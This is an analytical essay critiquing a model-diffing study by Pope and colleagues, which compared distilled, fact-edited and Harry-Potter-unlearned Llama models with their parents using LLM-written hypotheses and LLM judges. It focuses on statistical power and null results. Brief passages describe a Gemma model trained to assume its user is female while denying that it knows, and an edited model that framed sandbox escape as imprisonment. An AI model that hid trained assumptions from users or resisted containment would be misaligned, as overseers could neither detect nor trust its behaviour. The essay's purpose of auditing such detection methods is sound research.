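Pope and colleagues compared the unlearned model with its parent in one of three case studies. The other two applied the same method to interventions that changed the models more, so they provide a comparison for the unlearning result.

### Three interventions of different sizes

The largest intervention was reasoning distillation, which means training a model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger one. Here, a version of Meta's Llama was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. For the Llama version with 8 billion parameters, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a recipe of two to three passes through 800,000 examples in batches of 64, which comes to 25,000 to 37,500 training steps.

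Microsoft released the unlearned model and intended it to be "essentially equivalent to the original model" apart from its knowledge of Harry Potter. Microsoft says the model had 120 unlearning steps, but the benchmark scores it publishes with the model are for 80 steps, so they probably understate the damage slightly.

For the third intervention, Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B using ROME, a technique that alters a stored fact directly in the weights. One edit made the model give Tirana as the city where Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, was living when he died. The edits raised the model's accuracy at giving the new answers from 36% to 98%.

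The ten edits had measurable side effects, though they may seem as narrow as forgetting one series of novels. When Pope and colleagues checked whether unrelated facts about similar subjects had stayed the same, the average score was only 0.80 out of 1. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) explains that ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time and was not intended for large-scale use. Applying it ten times in a row may have made the side effects worse.

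### What the models were asked

The three prompt banks require different kinds of response. A Persona prompt gives the model a statement to react to, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", and a prompt from *TruthfulQA* (2021) gives it a factual question to answer.

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) collected the prompts in *BOLD* to measure social bias. Each prompt is the opening of a sentence for the model to finish, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". Nearly half of them (10,861 of 23,679) are in the sections on gender and race, where every prompt names a person, usually a real one. The model can hardly finish these sentences well without knowing some facts.

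Pope and colleagues collected between 16,000 and 82,000 responses for each combination of intervention and prompt bank. They ran the whole comparison three times, with 200 new hypotheses per intervention each time, for a total of 1,800.

### How many hypotheses passed

The counts and AUCs below are averages over the three runs. The AUCs are for validated hypotheses only.

| Intervention | Prompt bank | Validated | Mean AUC | Mean AUC in other contexts | Lowest AUC that passed |
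| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 0.593 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.618 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.610 |
| Ten edits | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| Ten edits | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.595 |
| Ten edits | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
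| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – | – |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 0.67 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 0.570 |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 10.0 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 | 0.569 |

(In their text, Pope and colleagues give the TruthfulQA and BOLD counts for distillation and editing the wrong way round. They tested only 15 hypotheses on TruthfulQA, so 25 of them cannot have passed.)

After unlearning, no Persona hypothesis passed in any of the three runs. On TruthfulQA, an average of 0.67 hypotheses passed per run, with a standard deviation of 0.9, which is consistent with two passing in one run and none in the other two. On BOLD, about a fifth of the hypotheses passed, mostly ones about vaguer and less accurate completions.

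Pope and colleagues describe the three interventions as a gradient, with distillation changing the model the most and unlearning the least. The Persona counts fit this description well, but on BOLD, more hypotheses passed after ten edits than after distillation.

### Unequal numbers of judgments

These counts are hard to compare because the judge scored 120 responses per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. At a cut-off of p = 0.01, a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.60 would pass about 33% of the time with 120 responses, 55% with 200 and 87% with 400.

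Reviewers of medical and ecological research call this problem vote-counting. The textbook chapter *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example of three studies with similar results. Only the largest study's result is statistically significant, even though one of the smaller studies found a bigger effect. Someone who counted significant results would wrongly conclude that the studies disagreed.

Unlearning produced the fewest findings even though its test was the most sensitive. This strengthens the main result, because the counts understate how much less unlearning changed the model than the other two interventions did.

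If Pope and colleagues had used 120 judgments, as they did for distillation, instead of 400, and got the same AUCs, they would have validated no hypotheses about unlearning on any of the three banks. The strongest BOLD hypothesis had an AUC of 0.644. With 120 judgments, a lone finding among 50 hypotheses would need an AUC of about 0.66, and too few others were near 0.644 for the correction to lower the cut-off enough.

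The comparison between editing and distillation on BOLD is less clear. Editing had more judgments per hypothesis, which would raise its count of validated hypotheses even if the two interventions had changed the models equally. The extra judgments can also lower the mean AUC of its validated hypotheses, because a hypothesis with an AUC as low as 0.59 could pass for editing but not for distillation. Editing's mean was still slightly higher, at 0.709 against 0.703, so the ten edits probably changed the BOLD responses at least as much as distillation did.

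### Averages over every hypothesis

Pope and colleagues also report a mean AUC of 0.50 on Persona and 0.47 on TruthfulQA for all the hypotheses about unlearning, including those that failed. These averages are more informative than the counts, because a count records only whether each hypothesis passed a strict cut-off.

If every Persona hypothesis had a true AUC of 0.51, so that the two models differed very slightly in all 135 categories, a single run would still validate no hypotheses about 84% of the time, and all three runs would validate none about 58% of the time. If the models were identical, all three runs would validate none 86% of the time, so three runs with no validated hypotheses can barely distinguish the two cases.

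The mean AUC can reveal a small but widespread difference. With 400 judgments, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.029, but the mean of 135 AUCs has a standard error of only 0.0025. If every true AUC were 0.51, the mean would be expected to fall four standard errors above chance. The observed mean of 0.50 therefore rules out all but a very small widespread difference.

An average AUC near 0.5 does not rule out a mixture in which some hypotheses describe real differences correctly and others get the direction wrong, since these would cancel. Checking for such a mixture requires looking at the spread of the AUCs. If the models behaved identically on Persona, about 95% of the AUCs would lie between 0.443 and 0.557. Pope and colleagues plot the distribution and describe it as tightly concentrated around 0.5, which is at least roughly what chance would produce.

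The individual Persona hypotheses printed in the paper also look like chance results. One was that the unlearned model more consistently resists others' attempts to change its goals. Its AUC was 0.567, but 135 hypotheses about identical models would on average include one or two that high. When the judge applied this hypothesis to other Persona categories, the AUC fell to 0.453.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the average AUC of 0.47 is too low to be chance. If the models were identical, the mean of 15 AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.0075, so 0.47 is four standard errors below 0.5 even if it comes from a single run. The most likely explanation is that the judge could tell the two models apart slightly, but many hypotheses described the difference backwards, as Pope and colleagues noticed on this bank. Such hypotheses fail the one-sided test, so the count of 0.67 probably understates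 the difference between the models.

The corresponding figure for BOLD can be estimated from the mean AUC of all unlearning hypotheses across the three banks, which was 0.502. If each bank has equal weight, the mean on BOLD is about 0.54, roughly nine standard errors above chance. The 40 or so BOLD hypotheses that failed would then have averaged about 0.52. By chance alone, they would average below 0.5, because this group excludes the highest AUCs. So the effect on BOLD seems to extend well beyond the ten or so contexts where a hypothesis passed.

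### How much varied from run to run

To check whether the results were reproducible, Pope and colleagues split the variation in all 1,800 AUCs into parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Intervention | 36.6% |
| Prompt bank | 0.8% |
| Run | 0.02% |
| Everything else | 62.6% |

The mean AUCs of the three runs were 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594. Pope and colleagues conclude that the method is highly reproducible, which seems right for averages. The run accounted for 0.02% of the variation in AUC, less than the roughly 0.07% expected if the AUCs were assigned to the three runs at random, so there is no sign of a difference between runs.

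Averages over 600 hypotheses can agree even if the individual findings do not. Each run has its own hypotheses, and the analysis doesn't test whether the same differences recur across runs. The number of validated hypotheses was also less stable than the averages. For Persona, it had a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 12 across the ten edits. Many of these hypotheses were close to the cut-off, which becomes more lenient as more of them pass, so small changes in AUC can change the count a lot.

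The 0.8% for the prompt bank measures only whether one bank gives higher AUCs than another when averaged over all three interventions, so it doesn't show that the choice of prompts hardly matters. Distillation gave its highest AUCs on Persona, while unlearning left clear traces on BOLD and none on Persona, and these opposite patterns largely cancel in the average. The statistical model has no term for combinations of intervention and bank, so this variation falls in the last row of the table, along with differences between individual hypotheses and the judge's sampling error. Sampling error probably makes up only about a fifth of that row.

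### The claim about false differences

Pope and colleagues state that their method "does not hallucinate differences" when an intervention has no effect or when the prompts do not reveal the effect. Their main evidence is the Persona result for unlearning. They got a similar result when they tried six combinations of the method's settings on Persona, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Unlearning never produced more than one validated hypothesis out of 135.

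They also ran a positive control with 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. For each trait, they instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to respond as someone with that trait and compared it with a copy that had no such instruction. When the prompts concerned the same trait, the method recovered it more than 99% of the time. With prompts about other traits, the rate ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a view that the model rarely expressed even when told to.

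Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each hypothesis matched the trait. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, it agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with a second 77% of the time. The two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, so the model's verdicts seem about as reliable as a person's.

This control shows that the method can find large differences. It gives little information about whether the method also reports false ones. An instruction to play a character can change a model's responses in many ways besides the intended trait, so a hypothesis that did not match the trait could still be true.

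The obvious test of the claim about interventions with no effect is to compare two copies of the same model, but Pope and colleagues do not report doing this. They use unlearning instead, and its effect on Persona prompts is not known to be zero. Their own fixed test found an 8.9-point drop in agreement with utilitarian statements, which belong to that prompt bank. The Persona result therefore supports the second half of the claim better than the first, because the method reported no differences on prompts that did not bring out the differences visible on BOLD.

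Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* includes a comparison of a model with itself. Pope and colleagues could have run the same check by comparing Llama 2 with itself on all three banks. At the 9.3 cents per hypothesis they paid in the unlearning study, this would have cost about $19 per run, plus the computing time for a second set of responses.

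## What can be concluded when almost nothing is found

Pope and colleagues found almost no differences between the unlearned model and its parent on Persona and TruthfulQA, and they count this in their method's favour. But a method that could not detect small differences would also have found nothing, and it would pass every other negative control too. To interpret a null result, researchers need to know how large a difference must be for the method to detect it.

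### The smallest difference a run can detect

If only one of 135 hypotheses passes, the correction for multiple tests requires its p-value to be no higher than 0.05/135, or 0.00037. The corresponding normal quantile is 3.37, so the lowest AUC that can pass alone is

0.5 + 3.37 × SE

where SE is the standard error, roughly 1/√(3*N*) for *N* judgments. A hypothesis whose true AUC equals this cut-off would pass only half the time, because chance lowers the measured AUC as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of passing, the multiplier rises from 3.37 to 4.22.

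| Judgments per hypothesis | Lowest AUC that can pass alone | True AUC with an 80% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| 120 | 0.679 | 0.723 |
| 200 | 0.638 | 0.673 |
| 400 | 0.598 | 0.622 |

Pope and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs 264 judgments for an 80% chance of validating a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.65, and 412 if the true AUC is 0.62. An AUC of 0.55 would take about 2,370 judgments, six times as many as they used for unlearning. These figures apply to a difference that exists in only one category; the cut-off falls when several hypotheses pass together.

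AUCs are easier to interpret as frequencies. Suppose a share *p* of the unlearned model's responses show a behaviour that its parent never shows. If the judge always detects this behaviour but scores all other responses at random, the AUC is 0.5 + *p*/2. With 400 judgments, the behaviour would have to appear in nearly 20% of the unlearned model's responses to pass on its own. If the judge instead gave all other responses the same score, 6% would be enough. GPT-5 must also detect the behaviour in the 20 responses it reads from each model, and a behaviour that occurs in 2% of responses has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from all 20.

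A difference confined to one category is the hardest to find. The mean AUC of 0.50 on Persona makes a moderate shift across all attitudes very unlikely. But if the models differed in only one Persona category, and a hypothesis about that category had a true AUC of 0.55, a run with 400 judgments would validate it only about 5% of the time.

Sensitivity also depends on the judge. Across the three prompt banks, Pope and colleagues validated ten hypotheses about unlearning with Qwen3-Next as the judge, two with GPT-5 nano and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The totals for the ten edits were 88, 50 and 42, in the same order. On BOLD, Qwen3-Next's AUCs for unlearning were significantly higher than those of the other two judges, which therefore probably missed real differences. But someone who used the unlearned model as a negative control and only counted findings would have rated those two judges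 as more reliable.

Tests of language models often have low statistical power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often eight safety test suites would detect a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. The chances range from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. The paper adds that a suite too small to compare two models may still be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is low.

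A null result can put an upper bound on how often a comparison method reports false differences, even if it reveals little about small real differences. If the method averaged one false finding per run on Persona, three runs without any would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true average is probably below one per run.

A measured effect close to zero is also weak evidence if the test has low power. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI judges depend on the wording of their instructions, reports 24 results for relevance judgments. Nine were within the range the researchers had declared too small to matter. But 13 of the 24 tests could not reliably have detected an effect as small as the one they measured, so the researchers decline to report relevance as a null result.

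### A circular argument

Pope and colleagues draw two conclusions from the Persona result. One concerns the method:

1. Unlearning hardly changed how the model responds to Persona prompts.
2. The method validated no hypotheses on those prompts.
3. So the method does not invent differences.

The other concerns the model:

1. The method finds the differences that exist and does not invent others.
2. The method validated no hypotheses on Persona prompts.
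3. So unlearning hardly changed how the model responds to them.

Each argument uses the other's conclusion as a premise. If the judge had guessed at random, the method would also have validated almost nothing, and both arguments would have seemed equally sound.

A run that reports nothing contains no false findings, whatever the unlearning did to the model. The argument about the method doesn't need its first premise to support this modest conclusion. Pope and colleagues go further and call the lack of findings "the correct behavior", on the condition that unlearning left these behaviours alone. They need evidence from outside the method to show that this condition holds. The argument about the model also needs outside evidence that the method can detect small differences.

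*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, reports an effect for GPT-4o on two tasks and none for Claude on the same tasks. The paper treats the Claude results as inconclusive. Based on the smallest effect the test could have detected, it concludes that the test does not produce spurious effects, but not that the test can establish that an effect is absent.

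A similar conclusion applies to unlearning. If GPT-5's hypothesis about a given Persona category had a true AUC of at least 0.61 in each of the three runs, it would have had about a 95% chance of passing at least once. The result therefore makes a difference of that size unlikely in any given category, provided that GPT-5 would have noticed and described it.

### Flat benchmark scores

The unlearned model's benchmark scores fell only slightly, which is the most obvious outside evidence that the intervention changed little, but such scores can miss changes in a model's responses. On the fixed yes/no test, the ten edits moved agreement with Persona statements by about 1.5 percentage points on average, yet Pope and colleagues validated 41 hypotheses about the edited model's responses to the same statements.

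The two results are compatible because the fixed test scores only the first word of a response. On statements about neuroticism, agreement changed by 0.5 points, but the original model's longer responses contained sympathetic first-person stories, while the edited model's cited diagnoses and psychological scales (AUC 0.729). On statements about escaping a sandbox, meaning a restricted test environment, agreement changed by 1.1 points. The original model's longer responses described sandboxing as a safety measure, while the edited model's more often described it as imprisonment (AUC 0.584). Across all categories, the change in agreement was almost uncorrelated with the AUC.

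A researcher who saw only the flat scores might have chosen the edited model as a near-null control and counted all 41 hypotheses as false alarms. At a false discovery rate of 5%, only about two of them should be false.

The fixed test can also detect a difference that the comparison method misses, such as the fall in agreement with utilitarian statements after unlearning. GPT-5 hypothesized for that category that the original model is more straightforwardly utilitarian and the unlearned model more mixed, which matches the direction of the fall. The hypothesis did not pass, and its AUC of 0.543 could easily be chance. But with 400 judgments, a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.543 would pass on its own only about 3% of the time, and it would need about 3,200 judgments to have an 80% chance of passing. The AUC in other categories was 0.562. The utilitarian result looks more like a small real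 difference that the method had too little power to confirm than a correct null, although it is only one hand-picked category.

Researchers can also compare the probabilities that the two models assign to tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send each model the one-letter prompt "x" several times and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly even between identical requests. The researchers average each token's values for each model, then take the mean absolute difference between the two models' averages. They shuffle the model labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. In their experiments, this test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

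The test would almost certainly detect 120 steps of unlearning. It could therefore show that the unlearned model is not an exact null, but not whether a reader would notice any effect of the change. *Diff Mining* helps more with the second question because it identifies which words became more likely. It can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even from unrelated text, when the model's responses show no obvious change. Using it on the Persona prompts would provide evidence about the unlearning that does not depend on GPT-5 or the judge.

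### Large differences as a positive control

Pope and colleagues' positive control compares an ordinary copy of a model with one instructed to show a given trait. They ran it four times for each of the 36 traits. Every run produced 35 hypotheses from prompts about the other traits, and on average 34.6 of them passed. The mean AUC was 0.94 within a hypothesis's own context and 0.88 in other contexts. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the injected trait, and on average 65% of the contexts produced a hypothesis that named it.

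The method therefore detected a difference far more reliably than it identified the trait. Hypotheses that did not name the trait still had a mean AUC of 0.90 and typically described something related but less specific. Some traits, such as atheism and support for gun rights, rarely came up unless the prompt touched on the subject. Prompts about wanting a large following led to the injected trait 95% of the time, while prompts about conservative politics did so 41% of the time.

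The differences in this experiment were very large and easy to see. In one example, the prompt was a statement that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary copy replied that as an AI it has no personal opinions, while the copy with a Hindu persona cited the Vedas, the Puranas and dharma.

An AUC of 0.94 is 0.44 above chance, while the validated BOLD hypotheses about unlearning were on average only 0.088 above it. Detecting a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many judgments. If 35 hypotheses were tested with 80 judgments each, as in the persona experiment, one with a true AUC of 0.588 would pass on its own only about 5% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that every stage of the method works, but very little evidence about whether it can detect small differences.

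### A graded positive control

A better test would use known differences that shrink step by step until the method no longer finds them. Epidemiologists already do this with artificial positive controls, because real ones are hard to find. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* created three from each of 160 negative controls, with effect sizes of 1.5, 2 and 4. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* reports that the size of a known effect is often uncertain or depends on the population, and that few research questions have known effects of several sizes.

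*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to tests of whether a defence protects AI agents from attack. The researchers randomly split twelve runs of an undefended agent into two groups of six, then altered one group's results as though a defence had stopped some of the attacks. For an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, their randomisation test detected a planted effect of 3 percentage points every time and one of 2 points 74.5% of the time. A standard test on one run from each group detected the same effects 29.5% and 12.8% of the time. A third, stricter test attributed none of the planted effects to the defence, even at 10 points, a weakness that comparing the unaltered groups would not have exposed.

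Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a graded benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, for example by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps or by deleting anything from about 0.1% of its weights to all of them. They ran 1,000 tests on each altered version and 1,000 on pairs of identical models. Their method reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of the weights. A method that compares sampled text, using ten responses to each of 25 prompts, reliably detected deletions only when half of the weights were gone, so it would pass almost any near-null control.

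TinyChange is less suitable for methods that describe differences in sentences, because nobody knows the right description of a model with 5% of its weights missing. A simple alternative would be to dilute the persona experiment. Researchers could replace a share *w* of the base model's responses with responses from the copy that has a persona, and compare this mixture with a fresh sample from the base model. If a hypothesis has an AUC of *A* for the undiluted persona, its AUC for the mixture is

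0.5 + *w* × (*A* − 0.5)

With *A* = 0.94, the chance that the hypothesis passes alone among 135 would be roughly:

| Share of persona responses | True AUC | 80 judgments | 400 judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.940 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.720 | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| 30% | 0.632 | 9% | 88% |
| 20% | 0.588 | 2% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.544 | 0.4% | 3% |

At a share of 20%, the AUC equals the average for the validated BOLD hypotheses about unlearning. The chances in a real run would probably be lower than in the table, because GPT-5 would have to write the hypothesis from a diluted sample. At a share of 10%, the 20 responses it reads would include only two from the persona on average, and none 12% of the time. An experiment would also measure this loss. At the unlearning study's price of 9.3 cents per hypothesis, 100 trials at each of the five levels would cost less than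 $50. The trials should use the same model, judge, prompts and number of judgments as the comparison whose null result is in question.

Diluting a persona puts the whole difference into a few responses, whereas a real side effect may alter every response slightly. Google DeepMind's rewriting technique could cover that case. One of the team's rewrites made responses about 10% longer, and researchers could vary that percentage. The team also varied how often the planted behaviour appeared. All 50 of its opening prompts were in English, 22 contained a number, four mentioned an animal and none had a spelling mistake, so a behaviour triggered by spelling mistakes would appear only if the agent happened to write one.

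The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying when it occurred, and it was generally better at the first. In one case it found that one model indented Python code by two spaces instead of four, but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal.

### A trained behaviour that two teams missed

Even a sensitive method will miss a behaviour that its prompts do not bring out, as happened with the version of Gemma 2 9B that assumes its user is a woman. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained it to make this assumption but deny knowing the user's gender. The training data included 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with responses suited to a woman, and at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. The fine-tuned model differed greatly from the original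 on new two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original scored close to chance, while the fine-tuned model did about as well as one that had been told the gender.

Kempf and colleagues compared the two models on 1,000 real user prompts. Their methods found shorter responses, more repetition and more factual errors in the fine-tuned model, but not the assumption that the user is female. The researchers confirmed that the model did make this assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to elicit it. They collected 200 responses to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

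More judgments would not have helped, because on these prompts there was almost no difference to detect. The judge was also inconsistent. It classified one piece of travel advice containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another with the same phrase as neutral.

Google DeepMind's agent writes its own prompts, so it could have asked about wedding clothes, but it also missed the assumption. It reported that the fine-tuned model wrote single short paragraphs, left code unformatted and no longer mentioned being an AI when answering safety-critical questions. The team checked several of these findings, and they seemed true. The team attributes the miss to the fine-tuned model rather than the agent, because the training had caused other differences that were easier to notice.

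That explanation is plausible, but an auditor relying on either team's results would still not have learned that the model makes assumptions about its user's gender. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts chosen to bring out such assumptions might reveal them. But choosing those prompts requires guessing what changed, which comparison methods are meant to avoid.

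## What can be concluded when validated hypotheses appear

On BOLD, the bank of sentence openings from Wikipedia, Pope and colleagues validated an average of ten hypotheses per run about the unlearned model. The hypotheses may have been validated because unlearning had a real side effect on how the model finishes these sentences. The findings may also be due to chance, or be an artefact of a fault in the method, such as a difference in how the researchers collected the two sets of responses.

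The unlearning comparison alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because nobody knows how much the intervention changed the model's responses to BOLD prompts. If Pope and colleagues had instead found ten differences between two copies of the parent model, only chance or an artefact could have explained them, because there would have been no intervention to cause side effects.

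*DiffSpot* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, provides this kind of certainty. It tests how well 13 models spot changes between two versions of a web page. Of its 4,400 pairs, 500 contain no change, so any difference a model reports in those pairs is false. Some models that found more of the real changes also reported more differences in the unchanged pairs. No open-weight model found at least 30% of the real changes while reporting differences in at most 5% of the unchanged pairs. Language models that look for differences can invent them, so the artefact explanation should be tested.

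### Ten findings by chance

If the two models responded identically to BOLD prompts, each run would have at most a 5% chance of validating a hypothesis. The chance that three independent runs would all do so is then at most 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

This bound does not distinguish a run with one finding from a run with ten. The counts averaged 10.0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so no run can have had fewer than seven. With 50 independent tests of identical models, fewer than one run in ten million would validate seven or more hypotheses.

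Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the runs were independent, which is doubtful. Pope and colleagues report 16,000 to 82,000 responses for each combination of intervention and prompt bank, and mention no separate batches for the three runs. These counts are probably per model, since 20 responses to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions would make 16,340 and 100 responses would make 81,700. With one response per prompt, BOLD would supply 23,679 responses per model. Each run needs about 11,000 responses, 20 to propose each of the 50 hypotheses and 200 to test it. Three runs without overlap would need about 33,000, so if they drew on a single pool of that size, they must have shared some responses.

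In the extreme case, where all three runs used the same responses in the same way, they would count as one run and the bound would go back up to 5%. But the calculation for seven findings concerns a single run, so sharing responses between runs doesn't affect it. The AUCs in other contexts are also evidence against chance, because hypotheses that had passed by luck would average about 0.5 there, and these averaged 0.551.

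Chance could still explain one of the ten, since the correction allows about half a false finding on average in a run with ten.

The TruthfulQA result is much less clear, because its two validated hypotheses seem to have come from a single run. If the models were identical, three independent runs would produce at least one validated hypothesis about 14% of the time, and two or more in the same run about 1.4% of the time. The mean AUC is better evidence of a difference on TruthfulQA, because it was too far below 0.5 to be due to chance.

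### Faults that could produce a difference

A biased judge could not have produced the BOLD findings by itself. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to longer responses. If both sets of responses come from the same model under the same conditions, long responses are equally common in both, and the AUC stays close to 0.5. This holds for any bias, as long as the judge does not know which model wrote a response. Apart from chance, a false finding therefore requires a difference between the two sets that the unlearning did not cause, such as a higher temperature for one model, the wrong parent model, or a different selection of prompts.

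The Persona results make several of these faults unlikely. Pope and colleagues tested 405 Persona hypotheses about the same two models over three runs and validated none. A wrong temperature or a wrong parent would probably have affected those responses too, so the fault would have to affect BOLD but not Persona.

Prompt selection is one possible cause of the validated hypotheses, because the judge reads each response together with its prompt. If the two models' responses came from prompts on different subjects, the judge could tell the models apart by subject alone. This problem would matter less on Persona, where every prompt in a context concerns the same trait.

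Pope and colleagues describe the samples that GPT-5 reads as paired, but one of the hypotheses suggests that they mostly came from different prompts. It compares the two models' responses about the actor Myk Watford and labels him a "Shared item", which would be odd if every item were shared. An average BOLD context has 474 prompts. If half are used to propose hypotheses, two separate random samples of 20 would share 1.7 prompts on average, which fits a single shared item quite well.

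If the researchers also chose the test responses separately for each model, the test is still valid as long as the choice was random, because each subject is then as likely to appear in one model's responses as in the other's. A non-random choice, such as taking one model's responses from the start of a file and the other's from the end, would be a problem. Nothing suggests that this happened, but comparing the parent model with itself would reveal it.

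### Vaguer and less complete responses

The content of the hypotheses makes a real side effect more likely. The summary of the first run draws on ten hypotheses, all from the BOLD bank. It cites eight as evidence that the unlearned model's responses contain more blanks and placeholders, and eight as evidence that they contain more factual errors. Six describe the model asking the user to choose or supply the missing words, and six describe generic filler in place of facts.

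The hypothesis with the highest AUC, 0.644, came from prompts about religious denominations. GPT-5 described the original model as giving specifics, such as the date 1906 for the name "Churches of Christ" and a figure of 1.5 million adherents in 2000. It described the unlearned model as often leaving items incomplete and making errors, such as attributing liturgical gloves to Buddhism. In another hypothesis, from prompts about careers in psychology and education (AUC 0.604), the original model is described as giving ratios and institutional details, and the unlearned model as giving vague generalities and unfinished sentences. A third, mostly about film actors (AUC 0.590), lists false claims by both models, including the unlearned model's claim that Gregory Peck wore a chicken costume.

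GPT-5 wrote these hypotheses blind, and chance differences would be unlikely to make the same model look vaguer across several contexts. The summary is weaker evidence because its instructions identify Model 2 as the modified model and include a request for side effects, which could encourage GPT-5 to group the findings as damage.

None of the BOLD hypotheses mentions Harry Potter, so the intended forgetting does not explain them directly. Vaguer responses fit the way Eldan and Russinovich trained the model, which treated generic words as the correct continuations of text full of names. Many BOLD prompts also give a name and leave the model to supply the facts. Lynch and colleagues had already used a different test and found losses in subjects related to the novels.

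The blanks are harder to explain, since the training text was mostly fluent prose and nothing in it obviously rewards leaving a blank. One possible explanation is that the parent model sometimes treats "Finish the following sentence" as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and does so more often after training makes specific words less likely.

A real side effect might also be stronger in some subjects than in others. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) studied eight versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology, each by a different method. The researchers wrote roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions on Wikipedia subjects at increasing distances from the unlearned subject. All eight versions lost the most accuracy close to that subject, and nearly all recovered with distance.

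If the Harry Potter unlearning follows this pattern, prompts about film should show a larger effect than prompts about religion. The AUC was instead lower for film actors (0.590) than for religious denominations (0.644), but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Two of the eight methods also caused steep losses at every distance, and a general shift towards bland writing might do the same. Pope and colleagues already have an embedding for every prompt, so they could measure each context's distance from Harry Potter and plot all 50 AUCs against it with very little extra work.

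### Small effects and disagreement between judges

The differences on BOLD are small. The validated hypotheses have an average AUC of 0.588. A behaviour would give that AUC if it appeared in about 18% of the unlearned model's responses and never in its parent's, and if the judge could not tell the remaining responses apart. The highest AUC, 0.644, would correspond to 29%. Both AUCs are probably too high, because a hypothesis is validated only if it does well on these responses. In other contexts the average AUC is 0.551, which corresponds to about 10%.

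GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite validated far fewer hypotheses about unlearning than Qwen3-Next did. They also disagreed with it about which hypotheses were best, as the table shows for the 50 BOLD hypotheses about each intervention.

| Intervention | Judge compared with Qwen3-Next | Correlation between AUCs | Hypotheses in both judges' top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | GPT-5 nano | 0.74 | 8 |
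| Distillation | Gemini | 0.78 | 8 |
| Ten edits | GPT-5 nano | 0.85 | 8 |
| Ten edits | Gemini | 0.89 | 8 |
| Unlearning | GPT-5 nano | 0.24 | 3 |
| Unlearning | Gemini | 0.56 | 4 |

Two random sets of ten hypotheses drawn from 50 would share two on average, so the judges' top tens for unlearning overlap only slightly more than expected by chance.

On BOLD, the unlearning comparison seems to contain more signal than Pope and colleagues conclude; they take the weaker agreement as a sign that it has almost none. If the models were identical, every judge's AUCs would scatter evenly around 0.5, so no judge's would be systematically higher than another's. But Qwen3-Next's AUCs on BOLD were higher than Gemini's (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰) and GPT-5 nano's (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶) for the same hypotheses, which suggests that Qwen3-Next detected a real difference.

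Gemini may also have detected some difference between the models, though it seems to have often scored them in the wrong direction. Its mean AUC for unlearning across the three banks was 0.480. If each bank has equal weight and each hypothesis had 400 judgments, the standard error is about 0.003, so 0.480 is well below chance.

Agreement between judges would not have been strong evidence either. On Persona, where no hypothesis about unlearning passed in the main runs, Qwen3-Next's AUCs still correlated at 0.55 with GPT-5 nano's and 0.49 with Gemini's. If one model's sample is vaguer by chance, every judge that reads it will tend to give a higher AUC to a hypothesis about vagueness. Ruling out chance takes new responses as well as new judges.

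### Whether the sentence is right

A validated hypothesis involves two claims, that the models differ and that the sentence describes the difference correctly. The evidence from BOLD strongly supports the first claim, but its support for the wording of individual hypotheses is much weaker.

One of the three unlearning hypotheses that Pope and colleagues print as representative starts "Model 1 centers on Guitar Hero and Western music bios" and attributes "legal/gossip and K-pop content" to the unlearned model. But BOLD prompts set the subject, so a model completing a sentence about a K-pop singer will write about K-pop whether or not it has unlearned anything. The hypothesis seems to list topics that happened to appear in the two samples, which would make sense if the samples came from different prompts.

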